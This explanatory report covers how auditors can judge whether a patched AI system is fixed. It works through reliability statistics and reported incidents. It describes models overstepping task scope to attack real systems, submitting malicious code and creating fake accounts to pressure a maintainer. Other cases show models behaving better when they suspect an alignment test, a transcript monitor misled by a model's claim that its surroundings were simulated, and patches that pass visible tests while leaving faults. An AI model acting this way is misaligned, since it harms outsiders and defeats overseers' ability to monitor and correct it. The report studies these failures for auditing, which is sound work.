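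At 95% confidence, the formula gives 2,995 clean trials. An approximation called the rule of three says that n clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore support a claim that the rate is below 0.3%, which may be far too high for a serious failure.

### Did the patch change anything?

An auditor may only want to know whether the patch reduced the failure rate at all. Engineers at Facebook had asked how long they should wait without a recurrence before calling a crash fixed. In *MCPA*, a paper on using large numbers of runs to estimate how often programs misbehave, Böhme (2019) proposes a rule.

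The auditor first works out how low the old failure rate could plausibly have been. Three failures in 10,000 uses give an estimated rate of 0.0003, but the true rate may have been lower. The usual lower limit, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the rate at which the chance of three or more failures in 10,000 uses is 2.5%, which here is about 0.000062. The auditor substitutes this limit for p in the earlier formula and finds that she needs about 48,400 clean uses for 95% confidence. If she had treated 0.0003 as the exact old rate, she would have stopped at about 10,000.

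Böhme's rule is strict because it requires that the plausible ranges for the old and new failure rates not overlap. Fisher's exact test, a standard alternative, gives the probability that all the failures would fall before the patch if the patch had changed nothing. For x failures in m uses before the patch and n clean uses after it, that probability is roughly (m/(m + n))ˣ. The table shows how much clean running each method requires after 10,000 uses of the old version.

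| Failures in 10,000 old uses | Lower limit of the old rate | Clean uses needed, Böhme's rule | Clean uses needed, one-sided Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000025 | 1,180,000 | 190,000 |
| 3 | 0.000062 | 48,400 | 17,100 |
| 10 | 0.00048 | 6,200 | 3,500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 1,500 | 1,050 |

It is very hard to tell from clean running alone whether a failure that happened once has been fixed, because a rare failure would probably not have recurred yet even if the patch did nothing. If the old rate was three in 10,000 and the patch had no effect, there would still be a 74% chance of 1,000 clean uses in a row and a 22% chance of 5,000.

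Fixes for frequent failures are much easier to check. Waymo had 19 school bus violations in Austin over roughly 13 school weeks. Böhme's rule would have required a little over three clean school weeks to show an improvement, but the next violation came only two weeks after the fix.

Both methods assume that the failure count before the patch is a fair sample. Developers usually patch a system because it has just failed, so that count is often high partly by chance, and the failure rate may fall afterwards even if the patch was useless.

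### How a developer's record enters the calculation

These methods ignore everything the auditor knows about the patch and the people who made it. Bayesian reasoning lets her include it. Let q be the probability, before any new use, that the fix works. If it works, the failure never recurs. If it doesn't, the failure continues at the old rate p. After n clean uses, the probability that the fix failed is

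(1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With q = 0.8, p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the clean uses reduce the auditor's doubt from 20% to about 8%.

Now suppose only three of the developer's last ten fixes held, so the auditor sets q at 0.3. After the same 1,000 clean uses, there is still a 46% chance that the fix failed. This developer's fix needs about 3,230 clean uses to bring that chance down to where the first developer's was after 1,000.

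| Chance that the fix works, before any new use | Chance it failed, after 1,000 clean uses | After 3,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 46.2% | 10.4% | 1.5% |

A patch history can therefore affect how long a developer has to wait before trusting a new version. A poor record matters a great deal at first but very little after enough clean use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, similarly argue that an assessor's confidence that a new bug fix is an improvement should be limited by how often fixes have made reliability worse in systems of comparable complexity with comparable procedures for approving changes.

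Short records need some caution. If a developer has made two fixes and both held, setting q at 100% would make testing unnecessary. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives 75% instead. For three successes in ten fixes, it gives 33%. The record also has to include every fix, not only those that outsiders hear about. It can also be hard to tell whether a fix held, because a fix for a rare failure can look successful for months without having done anything.

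The formula also treats a fix as a complete success or a complete failure, but many fixes are partial. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that the patch removed the failure, a 20% chance that it made the failure ten times rarer and a 20% chance that it did nothing. After 1,000 clean uses, the chance that it did nothing falls to 9%, but the chance that it was a partial fix rises slightly, to 21%, because rarer failures are harder to find.

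### A longer test after each failure

If the system fails again during the test, the developer repairs it again and the auditor has to decide how much more testing to require. Littlewood and Wright worked this out for the reactor software, as an alternative to repeating the original test. They start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then update those probabilities with all the test results, including those from before the repair.

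How much clean running a fix needs depends on how the regulator states the requirement. It could be 99% confidence that the software fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, or a 99% chance that it will get through the next 46 emergencies without a failure. The number 46 was chosen so that both versions start with the same number of clean trials.

| Failures so far | Total trials for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total trials for no failure in the next 46 |
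|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the first failure comes on trial 1,000, the repaired software must pass another 5,635 trials under the first version and 8,229 under the second, so repeating the original test would be too lenient. If the failure comes on the last trial of the original test, the first version requires only 2,033 more, because most of the earlier failure-free record still counts. The second requires 4,627, slightly more than the original test.

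Littlewood and Wright prefer the second version for safety-critical systems because it is always stricter after a failure and addresses whether the system will work when needed, which is what people living near a reactor would want to know. A 99% confidence limit doesn't show how high the failure rate might be in the remaining 1%.

Both versions assume that the repaired software has the same failure rate as the software that failed. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, so removing one may hardly help. They also acknowledge that the calculation makes no allowance for a repair that introduces a worse fault. For an AI developer that makes large changes after each incident, the calculation often underestimates both the benefit of the repair and the risk that it introduced a worse fault.

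### When the new version is probably better

An assessor may have good reason to believe that a new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine how much this belief can add to confidence in the new version in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can justify and then takes the worst result compatible with them.

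Suppose the old version's failure rate was known to be 0.001, and she is 90% confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the new version is exactly as bad as the old one with a probability of 90% and fails every time otherwise. Its expected failure rate is then

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.001) = 10.1%

or about a hundred times the old rate. A few tests soon rule out a version that always fails. In a variant where the assessor is only 99% sure that the old rate was 0.001 or lower, the worst-case figure is 11.1% before testing, 0.5% after ten clean tests and 0.104% after 1,000.

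But it never falls below 0.1%, however many clean tests follow. The assessor has only said that the new version is no worse than the old one, so it could be just as bad. She has given no probability to the new version being better, so no evidence can make that likely. This limit disappears if she can give the old version some chance of being free of faults. An auditor of a patched AI system can't do that, because the old version has already failed. She needs a separate reason to think the patch removed the cause, such as the q in the earlier formula.

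Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting with the old version's range of plausible failure rates and updating it with the new version's clean tests, even when the new version is certainly no worse. The result is too optimistic because an improvement may turn a high failure rate, which testing would have exposed, into a moderate one that testing is more likely to miss. In one of their examples, the old version's failure rate averages about 0.1%. After 100,000 clean tests, this method gives about nine failures per million uses, while the worst case is 26 per million.

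Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for an assessor's confidence that a bug fix did not make a program worse, since programmers improve a program more often than they damage it. The method is only as cautious as the beliefs the assessor puts into it, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes its conservatism as relative rather than absolute.

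IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, avoids this problem by accepting past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider that too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But they found that a good record for the old version helps only up to a point. In several variants of an example about fatal accidents, the benefit peaks when the old version has driven around 500 million clean miles. Beyond that, the worst case is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one isn't, so the new version needs more clean miles of its own.

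### How far ahead can confidence reach?

Even a large fleet takes a long time to collect enough evidence about the most serious failures. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving system does no worse, its developer needs 275 million miles without a death (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). If the assessor is already 90% confident that the system is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough.

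275 million miles would take Waymo about 46 weeks at its recent rate of about six million miles a week. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the miles must come from the same software version. Waymo replaced the release behind its school bus violations in less than three months.

Bishop and colleagues therefore propose a smaller claim, about a limited period of future use. The assessor begins with a probability q that the system is free of dangerous faults. For a single patched failure, q can again be the chance that the fix worked. If the system has completed N clean uses, the chance that the next M will also be clean is

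[q + (1 − q)(1 − r)ᴺ⁺ᴹ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − r)ᴺ]

Here r is the failure rate if the fix did not work. Nobody knows r, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. That result then depends almost entirely on q and the ratio of M to N.

With q at 82%, a clean run supports 95% confidence in an equally long period ahead. With q at 92%, that period is five times as long as the run. At 50%, it is a fifth as long, and at 30% about a tenth. After 1,000 clean uses, a developer with a good record of fixes could justify at least another 1,000 before the auditor looked again, while one whose fixes usually fail could justify about 100.

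This suits a gradual return to service. Suppose a company is 80% confident that its test cars meet an acceptable accident rate and will tolerate a 10% chance of an accident during the next stage. After one car has driven for a month without an accident, the company can run three for the following month. Bishop and colleagues offer this only as an approximation for the early stages, because they don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a self-driving car for public roads is free of dangerous faults. Collecting the evidence also puts other people on the road at risk, and they may not have agreed to it.

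Growth shortens the period in calendar time. For a constant fleet with one clean year behind it, a ratio of five reaches five years ahead. If the fleet grows by the same number of cars each month, the same ratio reaches √(5 + 1) − 1 years ahead, or about a year and a half. A chatbot's use can grow faster. If it doubles every month, next month's use will roughly equal all use so far, so a ratio of one never reaches more than about a month ahead.

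### Where the assumptions fail for AI

All these calculations assume that past uses resemble future ones. A system's overall failure rate is an average of its rates on different kinds of task, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose the patched canteen assistant misses an allergen in 0.01% of recipes with familiar ingredient names and 5% of those with unfamiliar ones. The same software would then fail on 0.06% of recipes in a school where 1% have unfamiliar names, and on 1% in a school where 20% do. Auditors should therefore count only failure-free uses in which the failure could have occurred. They should also count real use separately from tests, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

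Hostile users create a harder problem because they don't choose their inputs at random. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards may never occur in a billion ordinary conversations, but once someone posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day. Millions of clean conversations are therefore almost no evidence that no such prompt exists. The hours that skilled attackers have spent failing to find one are better evidence, though another attacker may still succeed with a new approach.

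Identical copies also make clean uses less independent than they seem. A thousand copies of a model that answer nearly the same question provide little more information than one. If uses come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n uses are worth roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 clean uses are worth about 200 independent ones. By the rule of three, they support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, not 0.03%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops limits that allow for doubt about independence, so an auditor doesn't have to assume it. A clean mile by any car in a fleet is also evidence about every other car with the same software, although those cars can all fail in the same week.

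A patch can also introduce a new fault, which counting recurrences of the old failure won't detect. *Controlled Update of Software Components* (Groš, Kovačević and colleagues, 2021) proposes running the patched and unpatched versions side by side. Both receive the same requests, but users see only the old version's answers, and a program reports unexpected differences between the two sets of answers. The team tried this on three web applications and sketched a way to decide when to stop. If engineers find and repair N differences after waiting a total of T hours, the estimated rate of new ones is (N − 1)/T. With three differences in 120 hours, the chance of a day without another is e^(−24 × 2/120), or 67%, so the patched version is not ready.

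Comparing patched and unpatched copies of a chatbot would be difficult because a chatbot can answer the same question differently even without a patch. Groš and colleagues handle random differences by first running two unpatched copies and learning which differences to ignore, but their examples are differences such as session codes and timestamps. For a chatbot, an auditor would have to compare how often each version gives unacceptable answers across many prompts. With an AI agent, the first different action can change what follows, so the two versions soon face different situations.

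Frequent updates make it harder to judge how much clean running is enough. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted trends to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. Waymo kept updating the software during that period. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* cautions that reliability doesn't necessarily improve with each version, so every version needs some road testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer methods that use evidence of safe operation from before a change when there is little data from after it. These methods still depend on the assessor's confidence that the change was an improvement or that the software has no faults.

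An auditor's confidence falls as updates accumulate. If she is 95% sure that each update leaves the system no worse, and the updates are independent, she can be only about 60% sure that none of ten updates made it worse.

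## How can an auditor tell a repaired cause from a suppressed symptom?

A long period without the failure can show that it has stopped, but not why. If the developer removed the cause, related failures should also have become rarer. If the developer only blocked the visible result, the cause remains and may produce a different failure when someone uses the system in a new way. An auditor can often tell the difference by testing cases the developer has not seen and by running the system with the patch switched off. This is much harder if the model can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave well only during the audit.

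### How a model can pass with the cause intact

A filter, an added instruction or training on near-copies of the failing prompt can make that prompt produce an acceptable response without fixing the cause. The developer may still believe that it has fixed the cause.

A developer may add an instruction only to its own product, such as a coding agent, without changing the model. Other companies' products built on the same model then don't get the fix. An auditor who tests only the coding agent can't tell how the model behaves elsewhere.

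Instructions can also lose their effect during a long task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Researchers restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A test that places an instruction just before the dangerous step would therefore greatly overstate how reliably the instruction works in a task lasting hours.

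When the patch is a filter, an auditor can check what the model does after it is blocked. Anthropic tested a classifier that stops dangerous actions in its coding product, and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in one incident and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's in another. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target once the classifier blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks the classifier would have been broadly successful against both, so a test that counted only completed attacks might have passed both models. The repeated attempts show that the filter did not remove Mythos 5's inclination to attack.

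### Patches that pass the tests and leave the fault

Software engineers have studied the same problem in automatic program repair, where a tool searches for a change to a faulty program that makes its failing tests pass. Deleting the feature that fails a test can be an effective way to pass it. Kali, an early tool that only deletes code it identifies as possibly faulty, performed about as well as the much more elaborate GenProg, according to *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018).

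Le and colleagues asked 35 professional developers to compare 189 patches from eight such tools with the original programmers' repairs. Five developers judged each patch, and the majority considered 152 patches incorrect and 35 correct. The tools are old and half of the patches came from one of them, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's tools fail. But it does show that the tests were a poor guide for the tools that relied on them.

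Language models have the same difficulty. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers check patches. In one study, two models repaired software using automatically generated tests, and the researchers then ran tests they had withheld.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the visible tests | 229 | 176 |
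| Of these, failed the withheld tests | 50 (22%) | 58 (33%) |
| Patches that passed the visible tests after more rounds of revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the withheld tests | 64 (25%) | 71 (36%) |

After revision, 44 more of the two models' patches passed the visible tests. But the number that passed the visible tests and failed the withheld ones rose by 27, so more than half of the apparent improvement was not real, at least by the withheld tests' standard. The revisions still helped a little, since 17 more patches passed both sets.

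Wu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports a successful repair should record each test's source and creation date, and whether the repairer could see the test, its results or a correct solution. Access to the results matters as much as access to the test, because a repairer who learns only whether a patch passed can keep adjusting it until it does. By this standard, an AI developer cannot call a set of prompts withheld if its engineers used the scores on them to choose between candidate patches, even if nobody on the team read the prompts.

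### How to carry out the audit

The auditor should begin by reproducing the failure on the old version, if she can still run it, with the same instructions, tools and settings. If the old version does not fail in her test, she can learn nothing from the new version passing it. She may need many attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. At that rate, an auditor who ran the same unpatched model ten times would have about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She can raise the failure rate by restarting the model from just before the failure, but she then learns only how it continues from that point.

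Next, the auditor writes down the suspected cause and which changes to the situation should stop the failure if she is right, then tests those changes one at a time. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. The model might have thought that the company was fake or that it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was a real, long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading of pages and data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The cause was therefore probably a mistaken assumption about permission, which a patch that taught the model to recognise real companies would not have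 fixed.

The auditor should also use the suspected cause to write new test cases. These should share the original incident's cause but differ from it in wording, setting and length. The repair team should not see the cases or the results until it has finished. Some cases should look dangerous but be harmless, because a model that refuses everything would pass all the others.

The auditor has to run each case several times. A model that handles a case correctly 97% of the time has only about an 86% chance of getting it right five times in a row, if the runs are independent. She should report results for each case as well as the average. If 100 cases with ten runs each produce 30 failures, three cases may have failed every time or 30 cases may have failed once. Three cases that always fail suggest that the patch missed part of the cause, and she can look for what they have in common.

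The patch may also have damaged something else. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) checks every repair by rerunning the relevant security test and all the tests of the program's ordinary functions. Both are necessary because a patch can pass the exact test for the reported fault and still fail tests of features that worked before, as Wu and colleagues describe. Security engineers see this often enough that *COMPASS* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has a name, "fixing-of-fixing", for a second patch that corrects a flaw introduced by the first. The paper cites an estimate that about 41% of software vulnerabilities have more than one patch, but many of the extra patches are copies for other versions of the same program or tidier forms of a repair that already worked, so the figure is not a failure rate.

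Finally, the auditor runs the new version without the added instruction or filter. Suppose the company behind the canteen's allergy assistant could have responded to the groundnut stew either by adding a rule about that word or by retraining the model. An audit of both patches might give these failure rates:

| Test | Old version | Rule added | Same version, rule removed | Retrained, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
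| Original recipe, 20 runs | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 40 withheld recipes with other unfamiliar names, 5 runs each | 30% | 29% | 30% | 6% |
| 100 safe recipes, wrongly flagged | 2% | 2% | 2% | 9% |

With either patch, the assistant passes the test on the original recipe. The rule did not reduce misses on the other names, and the failure came back in full when the auditor removed the rule. Retraining cut those misses by four fifths, so it probably changed something closer to the cause. But the retrained assistant also gives more than four times as many false warnings, and a cook who sees too many may stop reading them.

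A filter may be all the protection users need even if the failure returns when the auditor removes it, provided that every product using the model has the filter and later updates keep it. The auditor should check both conditions. If the developer has only retrained the model, there is no filter to remove, and the auditor has to rely on the withheld cases and the comparison with the old version.

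### Who decides what counts as a failure?

Good repairs can fail harder tests. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers wrote additional tests for 500 software tasks and found that, for 53 of them, some of the new tests required details of one particular solution. In another, reviewers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the original programmers' repair. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. An audit of a chatbot will also have undecided cases. The auditor should report these separately, because counting them all as passes or all as failures could reverse the result.

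An auditor with thousands of transcripts will probably need an AI model to grade them, and the tested model's reasoning can mislead the grader. One of Anthropic's monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious of the four incidents. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Grading a sample of transcripts with and without the reasoning would show an auditor whether her grader has the same weakness.

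### AISI's replay of its July incident

In a July test, AISI asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise, so the obvious explanation was that it did not know they were real.

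*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. The researchers edited the summary of its earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the code, then let it continue in a simulation with no internet connection. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

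Ignorance was therefore not the main cause, and a patch that only gave the model better information would probably have failed. The replay also shows that asking a model about a situation is a poor substitute for putting it there. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked details of the training.

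They then built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
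| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties. It did attack in the replay of the July incident, which started with much of the preparation already done. Its 0% is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back if attacking were easier.

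Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the new scenarios, but in the replay they, too, often attacked, possibly because they were continuing an attack already under way. Anthropic found a similar "momentum effect" when its scope reminder became less effective within a few turns. If momentum explains the replay attacks, the newer models have improved more at not starting an attack than at abandoning one, and an auditor who used only new scenarios would have missed the difference.

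### Two explanations for the improvement

The fall from 60% to 1% or less could reflect a successful repair, but the newer Claude models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Such evaluation awareness matters because a model that suspects an alignment test generally does not attack. The newer models may be less willing to attack outsiders, better at noticing when someone is checking, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

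A model that believes its surroundings are fake may instead behave worse, attacking because it expects no real victim. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The attacks were still outside the task it had been given, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a newer model is safer. Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated during the July incident, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing is real.

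Evaluation awareness alone could explain the drop in attacks only if the newer models suspected a test in nearly every run. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 does. It would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs to produce Opus 5's overall attack rate of 1%, and in 99.5% to produce Mythos 5.1's 0.3%. If a model mentioned a test in only 70% of its transcripts, attacks in the other 30% should have brought its overall rate to 18%.

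An auditor with the transcripts can make this comparison, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate of suspicion could be anywhere between the two figures.

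An experiment that varies the clues would be more informative. The auditor could write two versions of each scenario, one labelled as an alignment test and one with as few signs of a test as possible, and run the old and new models on both. If the new model attacks much more often in the second version, part of its improvement depends on noticing the signs of a test. If Mythos 5 still attacks when told that it is in an alignment test, awareness alone is unlikely to explain why its successors stopped. Making the second version convincing is difficult. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation so often.

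Records of real use avoid this difficulty, as long as other safeguards stop any attack before it does harm. Developers can search these records on a large scale. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training for signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and Anthropic found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about. To estimate a failure rate from such a search, the auditor would also need to know how often a model had both the opportunity and a reason to attack.

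### Did Anthropic's training reach the cause?

Anthropic, the developer, reported the same improvement in its September assessment. In Anthropic's own simulations of the failures, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The rates for the two newer models are at least 30 times AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of behaviour, including faking an identity and deceiving someone, and its automated tester tries to draw out misbehaviour. A failure rate from one set of simulations is therefore useful for comparing versions tested in the same way, but much less useful for estimating what a model will do in practice.

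Using Mythos 5 as the baseline also makes the newer models look better. In the same test, the older Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%. By this measure, the newer models improved on Mythos 5, which was unusually bad, but not on the models before it.

The results outside cybersecurity are more encouraging. Anthropic gave the models tasks in other fields, such as data engineering, that they could not complete without going beyond their permitted area. Mythos 5 tried to go beyond it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had tried in about half. A patch that suppressed only the behaviour seen in the incidents would probably not have reduced attempts in these other fields. But these were simulations too, and the models' awareness of being evaluated could have contributed to the lower rates.

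The best evidence that safety training generalized beyond particular failures comes from an experiment comparing the released Mythos 5 with a version trained differently. To make the second version, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued with a wider range of tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. Anthropic then used 12 scenarios that were not part of the training to score both versions for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret rules and evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the additional training about 2.8.

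Because both versions started from the same copy, this comparison is much better than one between Mythos 5 and a later model that differs from it in many ways. But it covers only twelve scenarios, and a model did the scoring. The additional training could also have made the model better at recognising tests, so both versions would need the same check for evaluation awareness as the newer models.

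Harmful habits learned in training can spread in the same way. Anthropic trained an experimental version of Opus 4.8 in conditions that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward. That version carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight regular models Anthropic tested did so.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now thinks its choice of which version to release probably contributed. It had trained one version with a few early tasks about accepting limits and another without them. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Its safety tests at the time had shown only a small difference between the two versions.

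## Can anyone still examine the version that failed?

Many of the tests in the previous section compare a patched system with the one that failed. Usually only the developer can still run the failed version, and only if it kept more than the model's weights. Outsiders can sometimes show that a hosted service has changed, but that doesn't give them access to the old version.

### What has to survive

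To reproduce a failure, an auditor needs everything that shaped the system's answer, including the parts of a hosted service that its provider can change without notice.

| Part | What the auditor can't learn without it | Can it change without the user seeing? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the model itself still fails | Yes |
| System prompt | Whether standing instructions caused the failure | Yes, unless the provider publishes it |
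| Filters | Which outputs the service would have blocked | Yes |
| Tools and their settings | What the system was able to do | Yes, if the provider runs them |
| Sampling settings | How often the failure occurs | Yes, if the provider chooses them |
| Conversation or sensor log | What the system was responding to | The provider can delete its copy |
| State of outside services | What a website or database returned at the time | Yes, and the provider may not notice either |

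An auditor who uses the wrong sampling settings can miss a failure completely. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely words. Suppose the model has two options, a safe word at 99% and a harmful one at 1%. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, which leaves the harmful word at about 0.01%. In 1,000 replays with the right weights but half the original temperature, an auditor would probably see no failures, whereas the original setting would have produced about ten.

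Outside services are the hardest part to preserve, because nobody can restore a website to the state it was in when an AI agent used it. So the developer has to record what each service sent back at the time.

Often even a record of the conversation is missing. *Why Most AI Incidents Are Evidence Failures, Not Model Failures* argues that many incidents escalate because institutions cannot reconstruct what an AI system told someone and when. The paper doesn't examine what caused the incidents, so it can't support the "most" in its title. But Wei and Heim note that public incident databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure.

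### How much did ChatGPT change in three months?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an early attempt to measure such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

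GPT-4's apparent collapse in mathematical ability may have reflected a change in how it followed instructions. In March, it usually worked through the steps as the prompt asked, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, its answers averaged about four characters, and it called nearly every number composite, which was right half the time.

OpenAI offered both versions separately at the time, so the comparison shows how much an update can change but doesn't show that the company secretly swapped models. The size of the change also depends on the questions. Chen and colleagues cite another project, ChatLog, which found that most shifts on common benchmarks were less than 5%.

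### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

A later method, described in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), can detect a change without anyone having to guess which questions it affects. It compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service today and one from a reference, which can be the developer's published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

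For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token, a word or part of a word. It then calculates

D = (average matches within the old set) + (average within the new set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new ones also match at 12, and an old and a new one match at 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If nothing had changed, D would be close to zero. To find out whether chance could produce a 6, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random sets and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, she concludes that the service has changed.

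An auditor who tests whether a model has changed will wrongly report a change about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In an experiment with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median chance of detecting a real change (its power) was 77.4%. The changes were watermarks and less precise copies of the weights, and the test was much less likely to detect a slight loss of precision.

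Gao and colleagues also tried the test on a small model, Llama-3 8B, that they had retrained on 1,000 examples. After a single pass through the examples, the test detected the difference more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor might therefore notice an unannounced retraining without knowing which incident prompted it.

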